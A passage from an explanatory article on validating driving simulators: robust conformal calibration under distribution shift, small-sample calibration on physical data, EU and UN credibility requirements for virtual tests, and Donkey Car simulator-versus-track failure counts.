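The other approach uses no weights and guarantees coverage for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi developed it for a broad family of distances in *Robust Validation* (2020). The simplest distance to work with is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, coverage can fall by at most ε, so the tester calibrates at 1 − α + ε instead of 1 − α.

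| Allowed distance ε | Calibration level | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5 cm |
| 0.02 | 97% | 7 cm |
| 0.04 | 99% | 9 cm |
| 0.05 or more | 100% or more | none |

Going from 10 to 50 per cent bends is a shift of distance 0.4. A bound of 9 centimetres covers this shift if the weights are known. If they are unknown, the same bound covers a distance of only 0.04, because the method has to allow for the worst possible shift of that size.

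Choosing ε is no easier than finding the weights. The distance between simulated and real images is close to 1. The tester needs only the distance between the two distributions of errors, which can be much smaller, but measuring it requires labelled cases from the physical car. With 100 of them, the largest difference between the two error curves is known only to within about 0.14, and this method fails at a distance of 0.05.

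Someone with 100 independent labelled cases from the physical car would do better to calibrate on them directly. Even 19 cases are enough for a 95 per cent bound, which is then the largest of the 19 errors. This bound may be wide and will vary with the set of cases, but it needs no density ratio or distance. The two extensions make more sense for small or well-understood changes, such as a different mix of bends for the same physical car, than for the change from drawn images to camera images.

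### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Agreement with physical tests is only part of what a regulator wants to know about a simulation. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers submit virtual tests as evidence if the simulation tools pass a *credibility assessment*. It examines five properties:

- capability, meaning what the tools can model and what risks come with relying on them
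- accuracy, or how well they reproduce physical data
- correctness of the data and algorithms
- usability, including the training that users need and the way the manufacturer manages the tools
- fitness for purpose in the conditions where the vehicle will drive.

The manufacturer has to document where its data came from, compare simulated results with physical ones and estimate the remaining uncertainty. It also sets and justifies the accuracy that each use requires, as there is no universal pass mark such as a correlation of 0.9. This makes sense because one simulator can perform very differently on different tests.

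The UN's rules also matter in many countries outside the EU. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a test track or a road. The manufacturer must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. For automated driving in general, the UN has published guidelines with a credibility framework much like the EU's. Its forum for vehicle regulations aimed to adopt binding rules in June 2026. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so rules adopted then could not take effect before about the end of the year.

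Under either set of rules, a manufacturer has to validate a simulator for the particular tests it wants to replace. It could make a reasonable initial case for using the Donkey Car simulator for noise and weather tests, where the simulated and physical cars had nearly the same number of severe failures, but it would still have to show that the same tests fail in both. Blur tests would have to stay on the track because they produced 36 severe failures in the simulator and 57 with the physical car.
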